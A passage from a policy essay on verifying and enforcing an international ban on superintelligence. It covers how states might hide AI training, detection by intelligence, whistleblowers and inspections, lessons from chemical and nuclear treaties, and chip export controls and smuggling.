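A careful state could avoid drawing power from the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so secret generation on that scale may be possible. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only in demanding conditions. Building the site would require a conspicuous marine operation, and ships would have to return for maintenance. The same study considers an ordinary-looking industrial building a much easier option, since trucks and workers can come and go without attracting attention. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding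 one at the top of that range would be difficult.

The state could also split a large cluster into small ones. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind method that cuts the communication needed between distant training sites about a hundredfold. With methods like this, a state might spread 100,000 chips over a hundred unremarkable sites that each draw 1.5 MW. However, each site would have its own neighbours, electricians and guards who might reveal it. If each site had an independent 2% chance of discovery, the other parties would have an 87% chance of finding at least one.

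A state could also hide the training in a declared data centre and claim that the chips are only running existing models. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested a power meter against this trick. Training repeats the same cycle, so its power consumption has a rhythm that the meter can detect. With the most successful evasion method, about one run in seven was still undetected after a day, but the run needed 93% more computation to get the same result, so three days of training on 10,000 chips would take nearly six. A declared site with a meter is therefore a poor place to hide training, at least when all the chips work in step.

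### Signals intelligence

Satellites and meters can show that a building uses a lot of power, but they rarely show why. An intercepted message between a minister and a laboratory director might reveal the reason. Intelligence agencies could also track orders for networking equipment or break into a suspected supplier's computers. The 2025 drafts classify this kind of work, along with satellite monitoring, as national technical means.

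A government that expects surveillance can keep the project off the internet and move data by courier. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate the project size at which signals intelligence stops working, because it depends on how well the suspect hides its communications. Intelligence agencies have reasons to keep their own estimates secret. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor another state's AI computing without its cooperation, which suggests that it considers current methods inadequate.

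### Researchers and whistleblowers

A secret programme needs people who know how to train advanced models. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide could contribute to forbidden research, few enough for intelligence services to follow many of them. An agency might notice that several specialists had stopped publishing, left their employers and moved to the same town. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission and inferred that they were working on an atomic bomb.

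A state could evade monitoring of its researchers by letting them keep their university posts, publish harmless papers and do the secret work part-time. It could also train new people unknown to foreign intelligence services. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two include monitoring where researchers work, and Scher is the lead author of both.

Interviews would make such cover stories harder to maintain, because inspectors could question researchers, technicians and hardware suppliers separately and look for contradictions. Scher and colleagues rate interviews as very useful to a government searching its own territory for clusters of 100 chips or more, but only somewhat useful to foreign inspectors for clusters of any size. The difference makes sense, because a government running a secret programme can coach witnesses and punish anyone who talks.

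Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers more highly, as very useful for international verification at every cluster size from 100,000 chips down to 16. The only other methods they rate this way are mandatory reporting and supply-chain records. One informed employee can reveal a site that satellites would miss. The 2025 drafts protect people who report violations and offer them asylum. A Narrow Path relies on satellites, aircraft and power records to find secret programmes and, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, has no provision for whistleblowers.

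Scher and colleagues expect plenty of informants, since states would sign such a ban only if many people already feared ASI. There is some evidence for this in the United States. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) reports that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for slowing AI development. Informants would be harder to find in a state laboratory, because it can select staff who do not share that fear. Asylum also does little for someone who cannot leave the country or whose parents would remain behind.

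The more people a secret programme employs, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. If each person has a one in a thousand chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 63% in a programme of a thousand people and 5% in a programme of fifty.

### The odds of finding it in time

Koopmanschap and Barten say it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies could achieve by combining all these methods. Outsiders can at most work through examples.

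If a hidden 100,000-chip programme has a 50% chance of exposure each year, the chance of exposure during 134 days of training is only 22%. If the state first spent 18 months buying chips and preparing the building, the chance of exposure before the end of training would rise to 73%. The enforcer therefore has its best chance of finding the programme during construction. If a state already has 10,000 chips installed at a secret site, three days of training add almost nothing to its risk of exposure, and the other parties will probably learn of the run only afterwards, if at all.

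*AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, imagines a deal under which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In one branch, a covert project has computing power equivalent to about 500,000 H100 chips, while the world has the equivalent of some 200 million. The project falls behind because its share is so small. The group also thinks the other side would very likely detect a project of that size, although it has more confidence in better technology that would come later, including lie detectors.

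Their reassurance applies less well to a full ban. In *AI 2040*, the legal projects keep advancing and stay ahead of the secret one. Under the 2025 drafts, everyone else would stop, so even a slow secret project could eventually take the lead. A ban therefore needs better detection than a managed slowdown does.

### How better algorithms shrink the target

All these odds get worse as developers learn to do the same work with fewer chips. If efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a task that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years. Those chips would fit in a building that resembles a small hotel, whereas today's 10,000 need one with cooling towers. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, the task would take about 280 chips in two years.

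The limits would also have to shrink. After two years of threefold annual progress, the 16-chip threshold would need to fall below two chips to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that monitoring them would be feasible or desirable.

Newer chips add to the problem because they do more computation per watt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement at about 1.6 times a year. Combined with threefold progress in algorithms each year, this would cut the power needed for a 150 MW task to about 6.5 MW in two years, below the range in which Clymer's program succeeded. Chip tracking can prevent the part of this decline that comes from newer chips by keeping them out of a hidden programme.

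Researchers disagree about the rate of algorithmic progress, and some estimates put it at sixfold or more a year. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues (2024), the source of the threefold figure, estimate that the transformer design behind modern language models cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. If a state made a discovery of that size in secret, the other parties would not know that their limits had become too loose.

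The rate may also be lower. A participant in the online discussion of *AI 2040* argues that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so the improvements appear only with a great deal of computing power. If that is correct, the historical average exaggerates what a team with a few hundred chips could gain. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a task that needs 10,000 chips will need only 1,000 after about two years, but at 1.5 times a year the same reduction takes nearly six.

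### Research that needs few chips

Another participant in the same discussion objects that as long as researchers can share ideas freely, they will probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, however tightly data centres are controlled. The enforcer would then have almost nothing to look for, because a few people could work with a rack of servers that draws less power than a supermarket, and much of their work would be thinking and writing code.

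Scher and colleagues accept the danger, so their draft restricts research as well as hardware. The restrictions also cover work that would undermine verification, but allow narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Governments would check compliance through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. They could also check the code of medium-sized training runs, which need approval, because an unfamiliar technique would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research. However, a competent secret team would keep its best ideas out of declared runs, and this check would then fail.

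The ban would probably do more to slow secret research than to expose it. Most progress in AI has come from thousands of people who publish, change jobs and build on one another's results. A ban would close the conferences, end the funding and deter students from entering the field. A hidden team could continue, but it would have to make discoveries on its own that it once got from others. Choussat and Khoja propose giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This would help to enforce a ban where many of the leading researchers now work, but it would not cover an undeclared government laboratory.

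The AI Futures Project is wary of restricting what researchers may say to one another. Its plan would slow algorithmic progress but require the ideas to be public, partly so that outsiders can judge how dangerous new systems are. In the discussion, the group said it was open to stricter limits if governments wanted them and could contain the harm. Secrecy is also risky when the states enforcing the ban are the ones most likely to defect. If American and Chinese officials oversaw each other's research in private, both governments would learn of any very efficient method, and each could then secretly run it on hardware too small for the other to find.

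Existing AI models, which declared data centres could keep running, might further weaken the research ban. A government could replace some of its human researchers with models that can do a growing share of AI research, leaving fewer people for inspectors to interview and fewer who might seek asylum. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before AI can substantially automate its own development, partly because more efficient algorithms could then make up for the limits on hardware.

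## Inspecting a suspected site and deciding that a state has broken the ban

A row of cooling towers on a small building, or an engineer's report of a locked hall full of chips, gives other governments a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove a violation. Under the 2025 drafts, they can seek answers through the complaint procedure in Article XI or the challenge inspections in Article X.

A party that suspects another of breaking the ban sends it a complaint, with copies to the Executive Council and to the Director-General, who heads the technical staff. The suspected state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days. If the accuser isn't satisfied with the explanation, it can ask the council to intervene. The council may request more documents, hold closed sessions with technical experts or call a challenge inspection. The state must open the site within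 24 hours of that call. In the meantime, officials from other parties may watch the site and search any person or vehicle that leaves it. The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

Much of this comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a suspected state 10 days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues cut this to five days because digital developments can spread quickly, and they suspect that even five may be too long. They hope the council will rule fast enough that parties wait for its decision before turning to sabotage or force.

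### The timetable and the breakout time

Inspectors may not reach a suspected site for six days, even if the council decides instantly, because the state has five days to explain and one to give access. If chips run at 40% of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s can perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, which is twice the ban's limit. A site with 100,000 could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the computation used to train GPT-4. Any cluster above about 5,000 chips could cross the limit before an inspector saw it. A 1,000-chip cluster would need a month, so inspectors would arrive during the run.

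An accuser can save the five days by requesting an inspection at once, which Article X permits. This also gives the suspect less warning, since it would learn from a request for an explanation which site to clean up. The website draft seems to give council members 24 hours to seek consensus before voting, so inspectors could be inside after two days. By then, 10,000 chips would have done about two thirds of the forbidden computation. The November draft sets no deadline for the council's decision.

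Delays in inspection matter more with AI than with plutonium or nerve agents, which leave physical traces that inspectors can find years later. Once operators wipe a chip's memory and the site's logs, the chip keeps no comparable record of what it computed. The operators can also easily remove the finished model before inspectors arrive. A model of 500 billion numbers at two bytes each takes up one terabyte, so they could carry it out on a portable drive or send it over a network.

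Hardware is much harder to hide than evidence of illegal training. An undeclared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents breaks the ban regardless of its use, so inspectors would only have to count the chips. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, and a state would struggle to remove them in 24 hours with foreign officials watching the exits. A hundred H100s fill 13 servers, which could leave in one lorry, so proving a violation at a small site might depend on searching departing vehicles. Challenge inspections are therefore better at detecting illegal clusters than illegal training. To detect illegal training at a declared site, the enforcer would depend on monitoring equipment that was already running when the training took place.

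Even 24-hour access assumes that inspectors can get to the country. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, had still not arranged this with all 193 member states 28 years after the convention took effect. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), 51 members had not named an airport or other entry point for inspectors, and 107 had supplied no information about the radio frequencies that inspectors could use. Only 75% met the rule on two-year visas or required no visa. An AI agency would have to settle these matters before its first dispute, or a suspected state could delay inspectors for a week over a flight clearance without openly refusing anything.

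### Who can block an inspection

The AI drafts adopt the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection but reverse its voting rule, so an inspection cannot begin until the council approves it. Under the convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council's members vote to stop it within 12 hours. They may do so only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote.

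| | Website draft | November draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to explain | 5 days | 5 days | 10 days |
| When an inspection goes ahead | A majority of the council approves | The United States and China both approve | Automatically, unless three quarters of the council object |
| Can the accused vote? | Yes, if it sits on the council | Yes, if it sits on the council | No |
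| Start of the inspection | Access within 24 hours of the council's call | Access within 24 hours of the council's call | Up to 120 hours after the state receives notice |
| Who chooses inspectors | Accuser and accused must both approve | Accuser and accused must both approve | The Director-General, from a list that states have already screened |
| Yearly limit per country | 20 | 20 | None |

The 120 hours come from a timeline in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that prepares companies for such visits. Negotiating the boundary of the area that inspectors may enter can take up to 72 of those hours. The AI drafts allow no time for this negotiation, which makes them stricter on paper, but it would probably happen anyway.

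The November draft's consensus rule is the larger problem because it lets the United States or China veto an inspection on its own territory. The accused country would also see the request, and perhaps the evidence behind it, before deciding how to vote.

If the council's only members were the United States and China, and the United States accused China, the convention's rule would bar both from voting. Nobody could object, so the inspection would go ahead automatically. Both countries accepted that rule when they joined the convention in 1997, so they could conceivably accept it again. But the law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the convention let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. China could reasonably expect the United States to act similarly over inspections of data centres.

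Even if a majority votes for an inspection, inspectors might not get into the site, because both drafts let the accused state reject individual inspectors. The technical staff would keep lists of approved inspectors, but this helps only if a state can't withdraw its approval once a dispute has begun. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification* required governments to say which proposed inspectors they accepted within 30 days of receiving the names, long before any accusation. The AI drafts would be safer with the same rule.

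The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles suggests another way around the veto. It had no council, and in its early years each side could carry out 20 short-notice inspections a year without the other's permission, though only at sites on an agreed list. The United States and China could give each other a similar quota and extend it to unlisted sites. Refusing an inspection would then itself be a breach, and neither country would need the other's vote.

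### The inspections that nobody has requested

The convention's rule is strong, but the OPCW reports that no member had asked for a challenge inspection between 1997, when the treaty took effect, and July 2025. Its staff have instead carried out improvised missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Governments still accuse one another in public. In 2026 the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* referred to "Russia's habitual use of prohibited chemicals".

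Several risks may explain this reluctance. The accuser has to supply evidence, which may reveal how it spies. If inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim vindication, and it can always respond with a request of its own. The council also reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and can consider making it pay some of the cost. States would face these risks under an ASI ban too, although their fear of an uninspected training run might outweigh them.

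The case against Syria was the strongest. It joined the convention in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, outsiders thought the OPCW had overseen the programme's elimination by 2016. In April 2018 a gas bomb dropped from a helicopter killed about 43 people in the town of Douma. No state formally requested a challenge inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, considered how a state might do so in response and called the idea "uncharted territory".

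The truth came out only after the Assad government fell in December 2024. Between March 2025 and early 2026, OPCW staff visited 20 locations and found at least two that Syria may have been obliged to declare (OPCW 2026). The new authorities also handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents, and in June 2026 they added missing facilities, materials and munitions to the original declaration. The Syrian human rights group SNHR points out that these additions confirmed what the inspectors had said years earlier. The AP reported in July that the OPCW had restored Syria's voting rights.

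The inspectors were right to doubt Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons, but they couldn't settle the matter until the government that made it was overthrown, more than a decade later. The world could tolerate that uncertainty about chemical weapons, but enforcement of an ASI ban is supposed to work within weeks.

### North Korea in 1993

The IAEA had more success in reaching a verdict on North Korea, but less in gaining access to sites. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The agency's samples pointed to several operations, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste.

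In February 1993 the IAEA's board demanded a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the board found it in breach of its obligations and referred the case to the UN Security Council, which asked the country to comply. North Korea later suspended its withdrawal and, in 1994, agreed to freeze its plutonium production, but the IAEA never inspected the two sites.

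The board went from a demand to a finding in only about five weeks because it could rely on the samples and on the refusal itself. An ASI ban could work the same way. Under the drafts, a state "must" grant access, so a refusal would be a breach even if nobody learned what was in the building. But a breach of the inspection rules is a weaker ground for using force than proof of a training run.

China voted against the 1993 finding and lost by a wide margin. With a seat on the November draft's council, it could have blocked the finding.

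### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had far greater powers in Iraq than either draft would give an inspector. The Security Council created it in 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, to find and destroy the country's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq had no right to veto a visit or reject an inspector, but it often obstructed inspections. In September 1991 its troops held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days after the inspectors found documents about Iraq's nuclear weapons programme.

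Inspectors took four years, until 1995, to make Iraq admit that it had produced biological weapons. They relied partly on trade records, which showed that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could have used. Records of chip sales could provide similar evidence against a defecting state. But the inspectors in Iraq were working in a defeated country with the Security Council's authority. They left just before the bombing of December 1998 and did not return for almost four years.

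When inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, the United States was already preparing for war. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. On 7 March the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme and said that documents about a supposed uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic. The invasion began less than two weeks later. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles and had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

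Iraq's own behaviour caused part of the error. It had lied for years and had secretly destroyed many of its weapons without keeping proper records, so it couldn't prove its innocence when it was telling the truth. Something similar could happen with AI chips. Outsiders can't trace the owners of perhaps a million of the world's chips. A government that had scrapped, lost or resold some of them before the ban would look much like one hiding them. Parties could reduce this danger by having inspectors witness the destruction of old chips and record the serial numbers.

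The Iraqi case also shows that a good inspection may not stop an accuser that has made up its mind. The inspectors were in the country and their findings were mostly correct, but the war still went ahead. Both AI drafts let a party act on its own judgement of the evidence, so they carry the same risk, which no inspection procedure can remove.

### How much an inspection proves

An enforcer could easily accuse the innocent. Suppose, using invented figures, that intelligence agencies examine 1,000 sites, of which 20 (2%) break the ban. The agencies flag 90% of the violations and 5% of the innocent sites. That gives 18 guilty sites and 49 innocent ones, so a flagged site is guilty only about 27% of the time. The agencies are right about nearly every site, but there are so many innocent sites that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than true ones.

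Suppose an inspection detects 80% of violations and wrongly reports a violation at 1% of innocent sites. If the inspectors report a violation at a flagged site, the chance that the site is guilty rises from 27% to about 97%. If they report no violation, it falls to about 7%.

| What the enforcer knows | Chance that the site is guilty |
|---|---|
| The site is one of those examined | 2% |
| Intelligence agencies flag it | 27% |
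| Flagged, and inspectors report a violation | 97% |
| Flagged, and inspectors report nothing | 7% |

A government that bombed flagged sites without inspecting them would hit an innocent one nearly three times out of four. Neither draft defines the "credible evidence" that a party needs before it uses force, and a frightened government might think a 27% chance of a violation is enough. A better rule would require a party, when there is time, to inspect the site or be refused an inspection before it uses force.

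A 7% chance of guilt after a clean inspection is low by the standards of a criminal trial, but a government that thinks ASI would kill everyone may not accept it. A second clean inspection would reduce the chance to about 1.5% if its errors were independent of the first's, but they probably wouldn't be, since a trick that fooled one team might well fool another. Leaving cameras and power meters at the site could help more than a repeat visit, because they would also make the site useless for future cheating.

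The results depend heavily on how common violations are, which nobody would know. If only one site in a thousand broke the ban, a flagged site would have less than a 2% chance of being in violation, and even after a positive inspection there would be a 41% chance that it was not. The 1% error rate may be too high for undeclared clusters, where inspectors can point to the chips, and too low for disputes about what a declared data centre has been running.

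Inspectors would also run out of visits. If all 67 flagged sites were in one country, inspecting them would take more than three years at the limit of 20 visits a year. A state could make this worse by building decoys, such as warehouses with large cooling units and no computers. The council can raise the limit, but in the November version both members have to agree, so a suspected great power could keep it at 20. The limit protects countries from harassment, but it would hinder inspectors less if visits that found a violation, or that a state obstructed, didn't count towards it.

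### Independent verification by the United States and China

The draft by Scher and colleagues partly makes up for its vetoes by having the United States and China each run a separate verification effort. Each would use its own intelligence agencies and receive everything the technical body collects. The two countries would also interview AI researchers and place auditors in organisations whose work comes close to forbidden research. In the early years, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips at declared sites.

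A veto would matter much less at declared sites, because American inspectors would already be inside the Chinese data centres and Chinese inspectors inside the American ones. If one government expelled them, the other would know within hours. A veto would matter most at an undeclared site, where the accuser would have only satellites, intercepted messages and informants.

More intelligence can sometimes replace an inspection. In the invented example, if a second source with the same error rates also flagged the site, the chance of guilt would rise from 27% to 87%, provided the two sources' errors were independent. Real sources often aren't independent. In 2003 the American claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories relied largely on one Iraqi informant, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted to lying. Satellite analysts and eavesdroppers might likewise both be responding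 to the same rumour about a building.

A veto is also evidence of guilt, though not very strong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a great power would veto inspections of 90% of guilty sites and 30% of innocent ones, because some innocent sites hold military secrets. A veto would then raise the chance of guilt at a flagged site from 27% to 52%. The accuser would now think guilt about as likely as innocence, and would have no agreed way to learn more.

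Even if Washington or Beijing were privately certain of a violation, that would not persuade the other countries that would have to take part in sanctions. After Iraq, many of them would want more than a presentation by the accuser. The smaller coalition members also have few satellites of their own, so they would depend on the council for inspections, while the two council members could manage partly without inspections.

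### Spying under cover of inspection

A government may refuse an inspection for fear of espionage, and experience in Iraq makes that fear reasonable. UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspection commission there, borrowed most of its staff from governments. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission as cover to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq had complained of this for years, and the reports damaged the commission's reputation even among governments that disliked Saddam Hussein. When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM at the end of 1999, it made the new inspectors UN employees.

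An AI data centre may contain more valuable secrets than a chemical plant. Inspectors might see customers' data, military software or new chip designs. They might also be able to steal a model's weights, which could help their own country break the ban.

Both drafts require inspectors to protect sensitive information and to pass on only what bears on the agreement. But in the November version, the United States and China receive the inspection results unfiltered, which seems hard to reconcile with that requirement. A French or Indian company could reasonably worry that a challenge inspection would give its trade secrets to its two largest competitors. The website draft at least requires the inspectors to be the agency's own officials, the lesson the Security Council drew from UNSCOM.

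Inspectors can learn a good deal without reading any data, by counting chips, measuring power and looking at the cables. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so, as If Anyone Builds It notes, slow cables effectively prevent training. A team could check the wiring of a military data centre with the screens turned off. This would not reveal what the site did before the inspection, when the cables may have been different, but it would give some assurance at little risk to secrets.

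The Chemical Weapons Convention formalises this compromise. The inspected state may shield equipment unrelated to the treaty and offer other evidence in place of full access. It may also refuse to admit an observer from the accusing country, but the inspectors must record the refusal in their report. This rule on observers would suit the AI drafts, because a state could keep out a suspected spy and the other parties could draw their own conclusions from the refusal.

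### When a company's or a province's violation is the state's

If inspectors find 2,000 undeclared chips in a private company's warehouse, the council still has to decide whether the state has defected or merely failed to notice them. The state may be in breach either way, because the drafts also require each party to prevent forbidden development within its borders. They don't specify whether a state must succeed in this or only make a reasonable effort.

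Under general rules of international law that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, the acts of any part of a government count as the state's acts, even those of a provincial government that disobeys the capital. A private company's acts count only if the state directed or controlled the company, or adopted its conduct afterwards. A state can still be responsible for failing to prevent private wrongdoing.

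The International Court of Justice applied similar principles to Iran in 1980. Militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, apparently without orders from the government. The court didn't treat the initial attack as Iran's act, though it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy. It found that the occupation became an act of the state once Iran's leaders had endorsed it and kept the hostages.

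This distinction is hard to apply to China. A Narrow Path would rely on national regulators independent enough from politics to stop training runs, revoke licences and even dissolve companies. But China's regulators work under the Communist Party and the ministries, and they tend to enforce AI rules in campaigns that follow political priorities. A regulator might overlook a series of under-reported training runs without anyone in Beijing deciding to break the treaty.

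Local governments could also obstruct inspections. Chinese officials advance partly by attracting investment, so they have a reason to protect a successful AI company in their province. During the national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. That changed only when the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed them. A provincial government could similarly under-report a data centre's power use, or delay inspectors while the company moved its servers.

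Companies could also deceive regulators. A laboratory might train several models that each fall under the limit and then merge them into a more capable one. An internal review board could approve every step without ever seeing the whole project. The drafts try to close part of this gap by defining training as any set of operations that changes a model's weights, but somebody would still have to notice that the separate runs belonged together.

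China's civil nuclear industry suggests a more realistic standard than requiring regulators to be independent. Its regulators work within a Party-led system, yet the IAEA inspects nuclear sites there alongside Chinese agencies. A ban could require each government to have competent regulators, open its records and admit foreign inspectors to the site, without changing whom the regulators answer to. Central government inspectors could work with the international teams, which would also help Beijing learn early what its provinces were doing.

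The United States would also have trouble complying, because American states compete for data centres with tax breaks and AI companies have great influence in Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rules for chemical inspections require the owner's consent to enter a private site, or a search warrant if the owner refuses. Under similar rules, an AI company could refuse entry while the 24 hours ran out. If a judge then denied the warrant, the United States would be in breach even though the president had wanted the inspection.

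A government's behaviour after a complaint is probably the best practical test of whether the state is responsible for a violation. A state that closes the site, hands over the records and admits inspectors within the five days has most likely been negligent at worst. One that vetoes the inspection or threatens the witnesses has made the violation its own, much as Iran did. But a government could blame a company every time inspectors caught one of its secret projects, so a second or third case with state funding or military guards should shift the burden of proof to the state.

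Whether a ministry or a start-up is behind a forbidden training run matters more for punishment than for stopping the work. The run is equally dangerous in either case, and both drafts allow Protective Actions either way. Parties could insist on an immediate shutdown and leave the question of blame until they decide on sanctions. If a government confiscates an illegal model from a company, the government then possesses it, so the other parties would want to watch the deletion and search for copies.

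## Export controls and sanctions

If inspectors confirm a violation, or a state openly builds superintelligence outside the ban, the parties can apply economic pressure before they consider sabotage or force. Some measures, such as export controls on chips, deny an AI programme things it needs. Others, such as asset freezes, make the country poorer for having the programme. An enforcer should distinguish between them because they fail in different ways. Smugglers can get around chip controls, while leaders facing an asset freeze may decide that superintelligence is worth the money.

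The table orders the measures by how much harm they would do to the country as a whole.

| Measure | What it takes from an AI programme | How soon | Who must cooperate | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa bans | Foreign training and contacts | Years | Countries where its researchers study or work | Raises the price |
| Asset freezes | Money held abroad | Days | The main financial centres | Raises the price |
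| Chip denial | New and replacement chips | At once for growth, years for existing clusters | Chip suppliers and transit countries | Removes the means |
| Equipment denial | Future chips made at home | Years | The Netherlands, Japan, the United States | Removes the means |
| Wider trade restrictions | Export income, power and cooling equipment | Months to years | The main trading partners | Mostly raises the price |
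| Full embargo | Nearly all foreign goods and income | Months to years | Every neighbour and large economy | Both |

### Denying chips and chipmaking equipment

Both 2025 drafts deny chips to states outside the agreement before those states have done anything wrong. Under the text by Scher and colleagues, parties would by default refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a non-party, and would need permission to sell it other advanced chips. The definition on If Anyone Builds It counts any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better as advanced. If the parties withheld permission, a non-party would therefore also lose access to many chips not used for AI, including phone processors.

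Parties could buy AI chips from one another fairly freely, but the United States and China would both have to approve sales of chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues propose stricter rules for equipment because a chip lasts a few years, while a factory can supply a country long after it leaves the agreement. The council could also cap annual global chip production to prevent stockpiling. These precautions matter most for a great power, since they limit the hardware it holds when it defects.

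Denying a state new chips stops its programme from growing almost at once, but its existing stock shrinks slowly. The Institute for Progress (IFP) found that developers have kept older chips in use for training frontier models for roughly four years. MIRI expects the hardware outside the coalition to dwindle as chips break down. A state that started with 100,000 chips, lost 9% of them each year and couldn't replace any would still have about 69,000 after four years. If its algorithms became just 1.5 times as efficient each year, the remaining chips could do the work of about 350,000 of the original ones. A state with a large stock could therefore become more dangerous even as its hardware wore out.

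The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, so a state cut off from the market would quickly fall behind in an AI race. But under a ban, as Scher and colleagues point out, the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the world's total. At Epoch's growth rate, each nine-month delay in starting a ban would also roughly double the computing power already sold.

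A state denied chips might also rent them abroad. The November draft permits this, on the theory that inspectors at the data centre would notice forbidden training, though its notes suggest that parties could ban such rentals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that today's American export controls assume officials can prevent cloud rental, check how buyers use chips and detect resale through third countries, but provide no means of doing any of this.

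### What smugglers get through

The American controls on chip sales to China, in force since October 2022, are the best available test of chip denial. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. A single cluster with the computing power of 660,000 H100s could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about three weeks.

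Trade records offer partial evidence of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

Criminal cases suggest that smugglers need few resources to move large numbers of chips. On 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer business, and accused him of sending $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports that one of his alleged orders was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million. At the usual eight chips per server, that order would have contained 216 H100s, more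 than 13 times the ban's threshold for a monitored cluster. Prosecutors say the buyers included the Chinese government, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

Suppliers' own staff may be involved in smuggling. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over the sale of 130 advanced servers to Chinese customers and described a senior Nvidia manager as the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that American officials have also pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks. Courts have yet to rule on most of these accusations, but an enforcer that relied on sellers to vet their customers would have reason to worry.

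Investigators also tend to uncover diversions late. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorising chips over mobile networks, notes that they reconstructed recent cases from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two people over exports that had allegedly begun in October 2022. Such prosecutions may deter other smugglers, but they come too late to stop a training run that takes a few months.

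Fewer chips would probably leak under a ban. Malaysia and Singapore, which do not require licences for these purchases, would have to approve and track them if they joined. China, the smugglers' biggest customer, would help enforce the rules. However, a defector could do more with a small leak. One per cent of Epoch's median estimate is 6,600 chips, which could reach the draft's training limit in less than five days. Denying a state chips is better at keeping it from building the largest clusters than at keeping it within the limit.

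Denying a country chips also encourages it to make its own. China maintains that American controls have strengthened its AI industry. In 2025 its leading chip company, Huawei, was reportedly aiming to make 400,000 of its Ascend chips, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argued that the supply was too scattered and prone to defects for frontier training. It also found that restrictions on chipmaking equipment were holding China back. The controls seem to have slowed China considerably without stopping it. A later threat to cut off its chip imports would carry less weight, because China has already prepared for it.

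### Measures that make a country pay

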